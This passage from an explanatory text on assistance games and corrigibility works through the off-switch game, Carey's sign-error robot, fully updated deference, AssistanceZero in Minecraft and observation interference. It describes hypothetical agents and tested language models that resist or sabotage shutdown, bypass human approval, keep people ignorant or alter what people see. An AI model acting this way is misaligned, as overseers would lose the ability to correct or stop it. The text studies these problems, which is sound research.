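4. Neither advantage can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot thinks the action could be good and could be bad, both advantages are positive and waiting is strictly better.

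In the desk example, throwing the papers out at once is worth 1 on average and switching off is worth 0, but waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7.

The theorem is a special case of a general result about the value of information. Free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, because the decision-maker can always ignore it. The robot learns from the person's response whether U is positive or negative, which is all it needs to know. The doctor's biopsy was valuable for the same reason.

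This works only because the person's choice depends on U. If lightning might strike the robot while it waits, regardless of U, then waiting is worth the average of U multiplied by the chance that no lightning strikes, which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that models the person as a random part of its surroundings would treat the off switch the same way, and would gain nothing by leaving it alone.

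### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the person makes the wrong choice with probability e. Acting at once is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. If the robot waits, it gains 10 when the action is good and the person allows it, and loses 10 when the action is bad and the person allows it by mistake:

10 × p × (1 − e) − 10 × (1 − p) × e = 10 × (p − e)

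When p is above one half, acting is better than switching off, so the robot only has to compare acting with waiting. Waiting is better exactly when 10(p − e) is greater than 20p − 10, which simplifies to

e < 1 − p

The right-hand side is the robot's chance of being wrong if it acts. The robot defers as long as the person makes fewer mistakes than it would by acting on its own.

| Robot's confidence (p) | Acting | Waiting, if the person never errs | Waiting, if the person errs 10% of the time | Error rate at which the robot stops deferring |
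|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 40% |
| 0.80 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 1% |

The more confident the robot is, the less human error it tolerates before it stops deferring. At p = 0.6, it defers to a person who is wrong up to 40% of the time, but at p = 0.95, it defers only if the person is wrong no more than 5% of the time. A completely certain robot defers only to someone who never errs, and even then it gains nothing by deferring.

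A machine sometimes ought not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler can't judge whether something is wrong. Smitha Milli and three co-authors later showed that a robot with a good model of a person who makes mistakes can serve that person better by sometimes disobeying. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises their result as a trade-off between obedience and value.

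To model human error, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the same choice rule as for the pedestrian, with the rationality parameter k. The person allows the action with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−kU)), where e is now the mathematical constant. With k = 0.1, the person errs 27% of the time when 10 points are at stake and 4.7% of the time when 30 are. Under this rule, people seldom err when a lot is at stake. This assumption is reasonable if the right answer is obvious, but many important decisions are also hard.

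When the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

σ² × S − |μ| × C

S is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the action as U rises, and C is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. The first term offsets this loss and is large when the robot is unsure and the person's choices follow U closely.

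Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied the robot's uncertainty in a version of the game where the robot first gets a noisy hint about U. Its average score was highest when its uncertainty matched the true Bayesian posterior. Extra doubt strengthened its incentive to wait but lowered the score, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

### Judging how reliable the person is

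The calculation assumes that the robot knows how often the person errs. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, considered the bell curve and the choice rule with k too restrictive, and replaced them with any distribution over U and any pattern of mistakes. The person may, for example, stop good actions more often than they allow bad ones. Waiting then beats acting when

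P(bad) × P(the person stops a bad action) × average loss > P(good) × P(the person stops a good action) × average gain

The robot defers only if the harm the person prevents exceeds the good they block. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that its action is good, and the person errs 20% of the time in both directions. If a good action gains 10 points and a bad one loses 10, the person prevents an average of 0.4 points of harm and blocks 1.9 points of good, so the robot acts. If a bad action would instead lose 500 points, the person prevents 20 points of harm, so the robot waits for their decision. Waiting is worth 2.6 points on average, compared with 0 for switching itself off. A robot that is confident its action is good may therefore still defer if it recognises that a mistake could do great harm.

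The general formula removes the dependence on one model of human error, but someone still has to supply the error rates. A robot that is 95% confident and believes the person errs 10% of the time will act without asking, even if the true rate is 2%. Designers could make the robot assume that people never err, which would guarantee deference in this game. But Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, warn that such a robot would learn the wrong lesson whenever someone approved a plan with subtly harmful consequences. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an older name for assistance games, and a corrigible machine is one that lets people correct it or switch it off.)

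### A mistake in the robot's own code

The theorem also assumes that the robot's beliefs about the reward are sound. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen when they are not. In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value is correct and advises the robot. But in 10% of cases a programmer has written a plus sign instead of a minus, so the robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

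The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person says, because both values are above 1. Half the time, the action loses 50 points. These losses occur in 5% of all cases and lower the average by 2.5 points. No outcome is worth more than 2 points, so the average result is negative.

Letting the faulty robot switch itself off doesn't help, because it has no reason to do so. The theorem doesn't apply here because it requires a correct posterior. The robot assigns zero probability to its formula having the wrong sign, so no order from a person can raise that probability. This is the same kind of misspecification as in the coin program, which considered only two possibilities.

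Carey then tries several repairs:

- He hard-codes the robot to shut down when told to. A working robot then earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can take a route that avoids the point where the person could give the order, it will, and the average is negative again.
- He gives the robot a large reward for shutting down. The robot then shuts down even when nothing is wrong, and achieves nothing.
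- He sets the reward for shutting down equal to whatever the robot would otherwise have expected to earn. This works if avoiding the button has a small cost, but fails if it brings a small benefit, for example because the robot can use the button's parts for something else.

One reply is that the designers should have included the possibility of a sign error in the prior. Suppose the robot gives such an error a 10% chance, and a person who wants the risky action wrongly orders a shutdown 0.5% of the time. The robot starts with a 5% probability that the action is worth −50. A shutdown order raises this to about 91%, so the robot obeys.

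Carey accepts that the theorem would hold if the robot were uncertain about everything that could matter. But he argues that nobody can compute with such a broad prior, and that the approximations engineers would use instead could contain errors. Milli and her co-authors proposed a check in which the robot obeys for a while and then tests whether its model predicted the orders well. Carey replies that if the check covers only some kinds of error, the robot remains incorrigible with respect to the kinds it misses. He would rather have shutdown depend on one small module that engineers can verify than on the whole prior and reward function being right.

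### When the robot has learned all it can

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the person's response is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised a broader version of this objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as an attempt to persuade Russell's centre at Berkeley that its approach won't work. The post imagines an AI system that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and is uncertain only about which colour that is.

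The problem can arise before the machine has finished learning. Suppose people have one of three goals, which the machine considers equally likely, and achieving the right goal completely is worth 10. These are the machine's options, with invented values:

| What the machine does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Acts now on a compromise between the three goals | 4 |
| Lets people switch it off and pursue the goal themselves | 6 |
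| Prevents the shutdown, studies people until it knows the goal, then acts | 9 |

If the machine had only the first two options, it would let people switch it off. With the third option available, it would not, because a capable machine can predict that it will learn what people want and pursue it better than they can.

Designers would find it difficult to remove this option without also removing the machine's reason to defer. If they made the machine believe that watching people reveals nothing about their goals, it would have no incentive to study them, but it would also learn nothing from an attempt to switch it off. Doubt that no evidence can resolve doesn't help either. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the machine then maximises the average reward, so it behaves as if it had a fixed goal.

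Defenders of the approach reply that the machine is right to stay on if the true goal is among the three and the machine reasons correctly. Judged by their own goal, people would get 9 instead of 6, so they would be mistaken to switch it off. The danger arises only if the true goal is not on the list, which is the problem Carey described, and in that case the error is in the prior.

Critics accept much of this but draw a different conclusion. People want an off switch because they may have got the prior wrong, and a machine with a wrong prior will resist shutdown just as firmly as one with a right prior. Uncertainty about the reward therefore can't protect against designers' mistakes in setting the prior. Every reply I have found depends on getting the prior nearly right, though there may be more time to do so if machines still have much to learn.

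### Asking takes time

The off-switch game has no penalty for asking. If the robot loses c points for each question, the advantage of waiting over acting in the worked example falls to 10 × (1 − p − e) − c. As with the desk, a robot that is confident enough then stops asking, even if the person never errs. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would probably never do anything its owner disliked, but it would be so annoying that it was almost useless. A robot that takes the penalty for asking into account will sometimes act without giving anyone the chance to stop it.

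They also find a problem when the game lasts for many rounds. Suppose the robot proposes one action in the first of 100 rounds and the person tells it to switch off. The robot learns that this action is bad, but another may be good, and it could spend the remaining 99 rounds finding out. The robot's best plan is therefore to ignore the order, do nothing for the rest of the round and propose the other action in the next. Letting the person answer "wait" as well as "go ahead" and "switch off" solves this, because "switch off" then means that no other action is worth trying.

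Freedman and Gleave find it somewhat reassuring that most of their robots, when they fail, pause or ask again and are unlikely to carry out the plan that the person rejected. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree and having people approve only small, simple actions, which are easier to judge than long plans. A commenter on their post objects that small actions can be the hardest to judge, since nobody could tell whether a single bit sent over the internet was safe.

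### When the robot and the person know different things

In the original game, the person has all the relevant information. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption but still assume that the person is rational, asking carries no penalty, and both sides want the same thing.

In the main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant has either legacy code written for version 1.0 or modern code written for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows what running the code is worth in each one. Not running it is worth 0.

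| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code on the newer system merely fails to delete the files.

Suppose the assistant always waits. A person with version 1.0 faces +3 or −5, an average of −1, and says no. A person with version 2.0 faces −1 or +5, an average of +2, and says yes. Saying no yields 0, so the average over the four combinations is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

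The assistant could also run legacy code without asking and wait for approval only when the code is modern. The legacy code earns 3 or −1. With modern code, the person says no to version 1.0, which earns 0, and yes to version 2.0, which earns 5. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 7/4. This is the best the two can do without talking, so an assistant that shares the person's goals will bypass a perfectly rational person half the time.

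If the assistant could tell the person what kind of code it had, the person could approve only the two good combinations, for an average of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2, and the assistant could always wait. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that one side can safely make every decision if it knows everything the other knows, or if the other can tell it everything.

A second example shows that giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In it, the system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, the code is type A or type B, and the six combinations are equally likely.

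| Operating system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the person can see only the first digit of the version number. The best plan is for the assistant always to wait. The person says yes on version 2.0 and no otherwise, for an average of (3 + 3) / 6 = 1.

Then the person learns the full version number. If the assistant still always waits, the person says yes on versions 1.1 and 2.0, and the average rises to 7/6. But the two can do better by running the code in every case except type B on version 1.0, which would lose 5. The person has to know when the code is type B, and the assistant can signal this by waiting only for type B and running type A without asking. The average rises to 8/6, and the assistant defers half as often as before.

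Waiting therefore acts as a signal, and the person's extra information changes which signal is most useful. Adding a way to communicate can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues construct cases where an assistant that always waits hardly ever does so once it can send one more kind of message. Signalling doesn't fully explain the effect, because more information can also reduce deference when the person ignores what the assistant's waiting implies. Informing the person can then even lower the average result, so the assistant may have a reason to keep them ignorant.

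Less deference produces a better result in these examples, but Garber and colleagues argue that it is still a concern because the shared score may leave out some of what the person cares about. An assistant that maximises the score will then bypass the person in ways they would not accept. The researchers don't know how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

### Choices that a person cannot rank

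In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (December 2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon argued that uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for safe deference. Before their off-switch game begins, the robot learns what a person wants from a list of the person's choices. They prove, as in an earlier version of their work, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), that if the person sometimes errs, deferring is never the best option for a robot that represents no uncertainty about the person's preferences. In 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices, a robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred, while robots using any of three approximations to the posterior sometimes did.

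They then consider a person with two conflicting aims. Suppose a customer-service manager gives a full refund 2 points for saving money and 8 for keeping the customer, and gives a store credit 6 and 3. If the manager weights the two aims equally, the refund scores higher, by 5 to 4.5. If the manager puts a weight of 0.6 on saving money, the credit scores higher, by 4.8 to 4.4. The manager may have no settled weight, and so may choose the refund one day and the credit the next when forced to pick one.

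A robot that assumes a single score for each option will treat these reversals as mistakes. It will conclude that the manager is unreliable and so have less reason to defer, even though the manager has not reasoned badly. The comparisons used in RLHF usually force people to choose in this way.

Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that they cannot rank two options, which economists call having incomplete preferences. The robot then learns several scores for each option and prefers one option to another only when its scores are clearly better. With this change, neither acting at once nor doing nothing ever beats deferring to a rational person. The theory does not determine which option to choose when they are incomparable, but Benavoli and colleagues expect the greater uncertainty to make the robot defer more often.

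### Putting the shutdown command first

Incomplete preferences help with deference, but Benavoli and colleagues argue that reliable shutdown needs more. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under standard assumptions about rational choice, an agent that prefers its shutdown button unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that many agents will plausibly believe they can do more good by staying on, and so will try to prevent a shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, in a broad class of situations, no single reward function can satisfy all five criteria for corrigibility set out by Soares and his co-authors.

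Benavoli and colleagues start by giving the robot a bonus for being off if the person has ordered a shutdown, and for staying on otherwise. But any finite bonus can be too small. If obeying is worth 100 points and each further task is worth 3, a robot with 34 tasks left gains more by ignoring the order. An infinite bonus would make every obedient plan infinitely good, so the robot would have no reason to prefer a useful plan to a useless one.

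Their solution is a lexicographic ordering, which works like alphabetical order. The robot first compares plans by whether they obey the shutdown command, and compares their value for the task only when they tie, so it can still choose the best way to do its work. Such preferences are called non-Archimedean because no number of gains on the task can add up to the value of obeying the command.

Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues as evidence that the problem is practical. Schlatter's team gave language models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a series of tasks and warned them that a shutdown would follow when they asked for the next one. Some models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the tasks. Most were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing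 instructions and is supposed to take priority. The models weren't designed to play an assistance game, so the experiment doesn't test the off-switch theorem, but it shows that a written instruction is not enough to ensure that a model allows shutdown.

With a strict priority, the robot obeys because its designers put obedience first, much as Carey recommended, and no longer because it learns something from the command about what people want. So it would also obey the toddler in the car. This gives up part of what made the original theorem attractive. Benavoli and colleagues reply that the surroundings must be able to cope with a shutdown, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an aeroplane's autopilot.

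They also recognise that strict priorities work badly when outcomes are uncertain. A robot that ranked "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive, because every journey carries a small risk of a fatal accident. They think a shutdown command is clear enough to avoid this problem. But the problem could return if the robot is unsure whether it will receive the next command, since it might then reject any useful action that made missing that command even slightly more likely.

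## An assistant that does not know the plan: building houses in Minecraft

The off-switch game contains a single decision, but most help takes many steps. Someone who helps a friend build a wall watches what the friend does, guesses what the wall should look like, lays some bricks and adjusts if the friend takes one away. A full assistance game models this kind of help.

### The parts of the game

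Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define an assistance game by these parts:

- a set of states s, each a description of the whole situation
- a set of actions for the person (a_H) and another for the assistant (a_R)
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state once both have acted
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which the two players share
- the reward parameters θ, which describe the goal and which only the person sees
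- a prior over θ and the starting state
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

Both players try to maximise the expected value of

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where the numbers count the steps. The person acts on the state and θ. The assistant acts on the state and everything the two have done so far. Since the person's actions depend on θ, they are evidence about it. Anything that encodes a goal can serve as θ. In a programming task, it could be a set of tests that the finished program should pass.

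Alan Fern and three co-authors described such problems in 2014 as decision processes with hidden goals. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan developed the two-player version and called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching, but in this game the person may choose an action because it is informative, and the assistant may wait or ask. Designers don't have to program this behaviour, because it is part of the best way to play. Neural networks that Mark Woodward and two co-authors trained on small games in 2020 learned to ask questions on their own, as Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) mention in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. But the games that researchers could solve had about ten possible goals or fewer, such as which gemstones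 to collect in a small grid.

### Why good help is hard to compute

Rohin Shah and his co-authors showed in 2020 that if the person's way of acting is fixed, finding the assistant's best response is a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning problem in which part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is the person's goal, and the person's actions are clues to it.

The assistant's posterior over goals contains everything useful in the clues, so a complete plan has to specify an action for every combination of state and posterior. The posterior is one number between 0 and 1 when there are two goals, and 999 numbers when there are a thousand. The assistant also has to compare acting now with watching a little longer, for every way the person might continue. If each player has ten actions, there are 100 combinations per step and 10²⁰ sequences of ten steps.

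### Houses the assistant cannot see

Laidlaw and colleagues, at Berkeley, built a much larger game in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubes. The person sees the plan of a house as a transparent blueprint laid over the world, but the assistant sees only the blocks already there. The world has 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each containing air or one of nine kinds of block, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. An action that brings the building one step closer to the plan earns 1 point, and one that takes it a step further away loses 1 point. The assistant needs to know little about the plan to help with some tasks, such as digging out a foundation that the person has outlined, but a great deal to add the last decorations.

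The team first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan, but without the plan it ended up building almost nothing. An untrained assistant places most blocks wrongly, so its early rewards mainly train it to stop placing blocks.

The assistant has trouble detecting later improvements. An assistant that is right 60% of the time gains an average of 0.2 points per block, but each block earns +1 or −1, so it takes roughly a hundred blocks to tell that average from zero. The shared reward also includes points from the person's actions, which add more noise and which the assistant can barely influence.

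Two adjustments raised the assistant's share of the house to 7%. One added a training signal for placing correct blocks. The other rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this second adjustment could be dangerous, because such an assistant may have a reason to stop the person from building.

### Separating the guess from the move

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned to play chess and Go better than any human by playing against itself. AlphaZero looks ahead with a tree search, which simulates promising sequences of moves, and uses a neural network to evaluate the resulting positions. This works in chess because the rules specify the result of each move and who has won. In the building game, the assistant is not told what the person will do next or whether a block is correct.

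The AssistanceZero network therefore has four outputs. Two are the same as in AlphaZero: how promising each action looks, and how much reward to expect from here on. The third gives, for every cell, the probability of each kind of block in the plan, and the fourth gives the probability of each action the person might take next. The search repeats these steps many times before each move:

1. Choose an assistant action that did well in earlier simulations, or that looks promising and has had few trials.
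2. Draw an action for the person from the predicted probabilities.
3. Update the imagined building and estimate the reward from the predicted plan.
4. On reaching a new situation, let the network judge it, and pass the result back to the actions that led there.

If the network gives stone a probability of 70% in an empty cell, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. At 45%, it is worth −0.1. An assistant that looked only one step ahead would therefore place a block when it was more than half sure. The search can also find that waiting is better, because each simulated future includes a new prediction based on what the person has done by then.

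The assistant trains by playing with a simulated person. The true plan is available during training, so the network can learn to predict it directly instead of learning from noisy rewards. The table gives averages over 1,000 games with houses outside the training set.

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
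| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with both adjustments | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Switching off the search after training made no difference, so AssistanceZero's advantage did not come from extra computation during the game. In a separate test, the assistant's share fell to about zero without the network's memory of earlier steps.

### How far the method is Bayesian

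AssistanceZero trains a network to approximate the Bayesian posterior over plans without applying Bayes' rule. Training scores each prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true plan, and the exact posterior gets the best possible average score. The training houses act as the prior, and the simulated person's behaviour supplies the likelihood. A perfectly trained network would therefore reproduce the exact posterior for that prior and that person. There are too many possible plans for anyone to compute this posterior and check how close the real network comes to it.

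The network gives each cell its own probabilities, so a single prediction cannot express links between cells. Suppose two blocks are either both stone or both wood, with equal chances. The network can give each a 50% chance of being stone, but this implies a 25% chance that both are, when the right figure is 50%. This error does less harm than one might expect, because rewards add up cell by cell and the value of the next block therefore depends only on the probabilities for its own cell. Once the person places one stone block, the network also makes a new prediction for the other.

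Like other networks with one fixed setting of their weights, this network may be badly wrong about a house unlike any in its training data. It also represents no uncertainty about the scoring rule. Every goal it can represent is a finished building, so it cannot represent the goal of a player who would rather build slowly and alone.

### Making a simulated person

Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. In half of the sessions, an experienced player helped without seeing the plan. The team then compared several models of a human builder. The next table shows each model's loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to what real people did when building alone.

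| Model of the person | Loss | House completed after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Reward-maximising, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation of the recordings | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with tree search | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real players | – | 80% | 95% |

The first model approximates the choice rule with k, which much of inverse reinforcement learning and the off-switch game rely on. It was the worst at predicting real players. Assistants trained with either reward-maximising model were the least helpful to other simulated people. The pure imitation model predicted single actions well, but its small errors built up and it fell behind. The team chose the last model, which searches for rewarding actions while staying close to what people tend to do.

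### Sixteen players

For comparison, the researchers also trained an assistant the way developers commonly start training chatbots. It first learned to predict a builder's actions without seeing the plan, and then to imitate the human helper. The chosen simulated person needed 245 actions alone, 241 with the imitating assistant and 179 with AssistanceZero.

Sixteen study participants then each did a practice round and built the same house four times: alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. The order varied between participants to balance the effect of practice, and they didn't know which assistant they had. With AssistanceZero, they placed and broke significantly fewer blocks than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert.

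This is good evidence that the assistant can help real people, although the sample was small and the task had a single correct result. It does not show that assistance games are better than RLHF, which Laidlaw and colleagues left out because it is hard to judge an action such as a step to the left in isolation.

The assistant's handling of corrections impressed participants. In one case that Laidlaw and colleagues show on video, it had built the stone walls one block too high. The player broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then helped to break the rest. Nobody had programmed this response. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant gives the higher walls a probability of 80%, and that players break a correct block 1% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time. One broken block divides the odds on the higher walls by 30, which lowers their probability to 12%. If walls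 in the training houses were mostly level, the broken block is evidence against the whole top row.

### Guarantees for repeated games

AssistanceZero comes with no proof that it finds the best way to help. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves what is possible in a simpler game that repeats many times. In each round, the person sees a goal, which may differ from the last one, and acts. The assistant sees only that action and responds, and then both learn the reward.

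Even a small game of this kind, with ten goals and five actions for each player, has 5¹⁰ × 5⁵ (about 30 billion) pairs of policies, too many to try one by one. But once the assistant has fixed its response to each human action, the person can choose the action that, together with its response, best suits the current goal. Adding another combination of action and response helps less when the person already has many to choose from, and efficient algorithms exist for problems with such diminishing returns. These algorithms achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward of the best fixed pair of policies, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round as the game goes on.

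No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every game unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problems, are the same, and most researchers believe they are different. The guarantee also requires the person to follow a prescribed learning algorithm, which real people will not do, and it does not cover goals that change in response to the assistant.

### Reading an action as a hint

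*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, Princeton, 2026) studies games in which a single action can reveal the goal. In one game, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

The person puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes the person is ignoring it reasons that someone who wants A would always do this and someone who wants B would do it half the time. If its prior for A was 25%, the posterior is

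0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 40%

The robot therefore puts its own block on top and completes B. It would also have completed B if the person had started on top. A person who wants A cannot stop it, and greater confidence in the person's rationality would not help.

The better robot assumes that the person is trying to be understood. Someone who wants B can signal it clearly by starting on top, with no disadvantage. The robot therefore concludes that a block at the side means A, whatever the prior was, and completes A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a single round of this reasoning gives the best possible result if every goal has its own signalling actions and using them has no disadvantage.

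These conditions are demanding. There must be at least as many actions as goals, but the Minecraft game has over 20,000 actions and more than 10⁴⁰⁰ plans. The person also has to know that the robot is looking for hints. A player who wants B but starts at the side without thinking will get A, whereas the simpler robot would have built B. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that responds more strongly to people's actions gives them more control even when its model of them is inaccurate. Their tests were calculations on this example and involved no people.

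### What the assistant lets a person see

RLHF rewards an assistant for what people believe it has done, so the assistant can get more reward by deceiving them. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the true goal, so the assistant gets no reward for only appearing to succeed.

Emmons and colleagues give the example of an assistant that installs software on a remote machine where logging is off. The installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. With no log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so the person does nothing and both get 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, the person runs the experiment only after a success, for an average of +0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, which reveals its own failures. In 2024, Leon Lang and his co-authors showed that RLHF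 can reward a system for hiding error messages.

However, Emmons and colleagues also prove that an assistant with exactly the person's goals may have reasons to interfere with what the person sees:

- It may know something it has no way to say. If the person is choosing a software version from a list and only the assistant knows which versions are compatible, it does best to delete the others from the list.
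- It may want to learn a preference. A choice between two similar computers says nothing about whether the person prefers a different type, so the assistant may mislabel one of them and watch what the person picks.
- It may want to prevent mistakes. A short summary can lead to better choices than a full manual.

The last case follows from the choice rule with k. Suppose one of two settings is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal chances. A person who reads the manual learns which setting is better and by how much, while a person who reads the summary learns only which is better. With k = 1, the manual reader picks the better setting 73% of the time when it is worth 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, for an average value of 3.86. The summary reader expects the better setting to be worth 4 and picks it 98% of the time, for an average value of 3.93.

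If the two can talk freely, the first two reasons disappear, because the assistant can say what it knows and the person can say what they want. Emmons and colleagues caution that real communication takes effort and can fail. They call the behaviour interference instead of deception because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs, though someone who chose a computer by its false label without knowing that policy would probably call it deception.

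### From blocks to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues also outline how to train a language model through an assistance game. The actions are messages, and θ is a written description of a task. One language model is given this description and plays the person, and another judges at the end whether the conversation accomplished the task. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions when a request is unclear, and it could not succeed just by fooling the simulated person, because a different model judges the result.

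Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) carried out something very close to this plan on a small scale in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, although they present it as a study of simulated users. They trained an assistant with 3 billion weights in conversations of up to five turns. The judges had access to the user's hidden intention, but the assistant did not. The simulated user was an ordinary language model in one version and a model trained on real people's messages to chatbots in the other.

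The team then had 283 people compare assistants on writing tasks. The assistant trained with the role-playing model beat the untrained assistant 51% of the time, no better than chance, while the one trained with the more realistic user beat it 58% of the time. In separate automated tests, using a larger role-playing model did not clearly improve the assistant, but using a larger model of real users did. As in Minecraft, the assistant helped more when the simulated person it trained with was more like a real one. The judges are a weak point because they reintroduce a proxy reward that training can exploit, so Suh and colleagues used different judges for the automated tests.

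*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) cites several other projects that train assistants with simulated users, including one that uses a judge to discourage deception.

Other researchers leave the language model unchanged and add goal inference around it. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) argues that people form their goals as they talk, so an assistant cannot rely on a fixed list of goals. A shopper may start with "cake ingredients" and only later add "no dairy". In this method, a language model proposes goals in words, compares them in pairs to see which fits the conversation better, and drops the unlikely ones. On 30 multiple-choice questions, the pairwise comparisons always found the right answer when it was among the candidates. When the model had to generate the candidates itself, accuracy fell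 to 33%, about the same as for simpler methods. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a construction task with human partners, a language-model helper needed fewer steps and earned more trust when it reasoned about its partner's hidden goal.

An assistant can also help without inferring a goal. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a programming assistant to increase the user's ability to make the changes they want, and to leave important decisions to the user. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time, although it made 38% fewer suggestions.

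## Choosing when unsure which moral theory is right: agents facing trolley problems

An assistant may know exactly what a person wants and still have reason to doubt that what they want is right. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts, but not how much she owes to distant strangers. An assistant in an assistance game could learn that Alice would rather have the meal, but that would not settle what she ought to do.

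Philosophers call uncertainty about which moral theory is right "moral uncertainty", and the probability a person gives to a theory their "credence" in it. Credences work like priors, but it is hard to see how evidence could revise them, because two theories that differ only about what is right predict the same observations. Designers therefore usually set the credences themselves or survey the people affected.

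Moral uncertainty also weakens the case for deference. In the off-switch game, the person knows what the robot's action is worth, but nobody knows which moral theory is right. An order to stop is therefore evidence about morality only to the extent that the person judges moral questions well. The post *a conflict between ai alignment and philosophical competence* points out that if there is an objective morality, a machine may be obliged to follow it instead of human wishes. A machine that thinks this is possible can't be certain that doing what people want is right. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that humanity's moral record is bad enough that an AI system aligned with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one.

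### An old question

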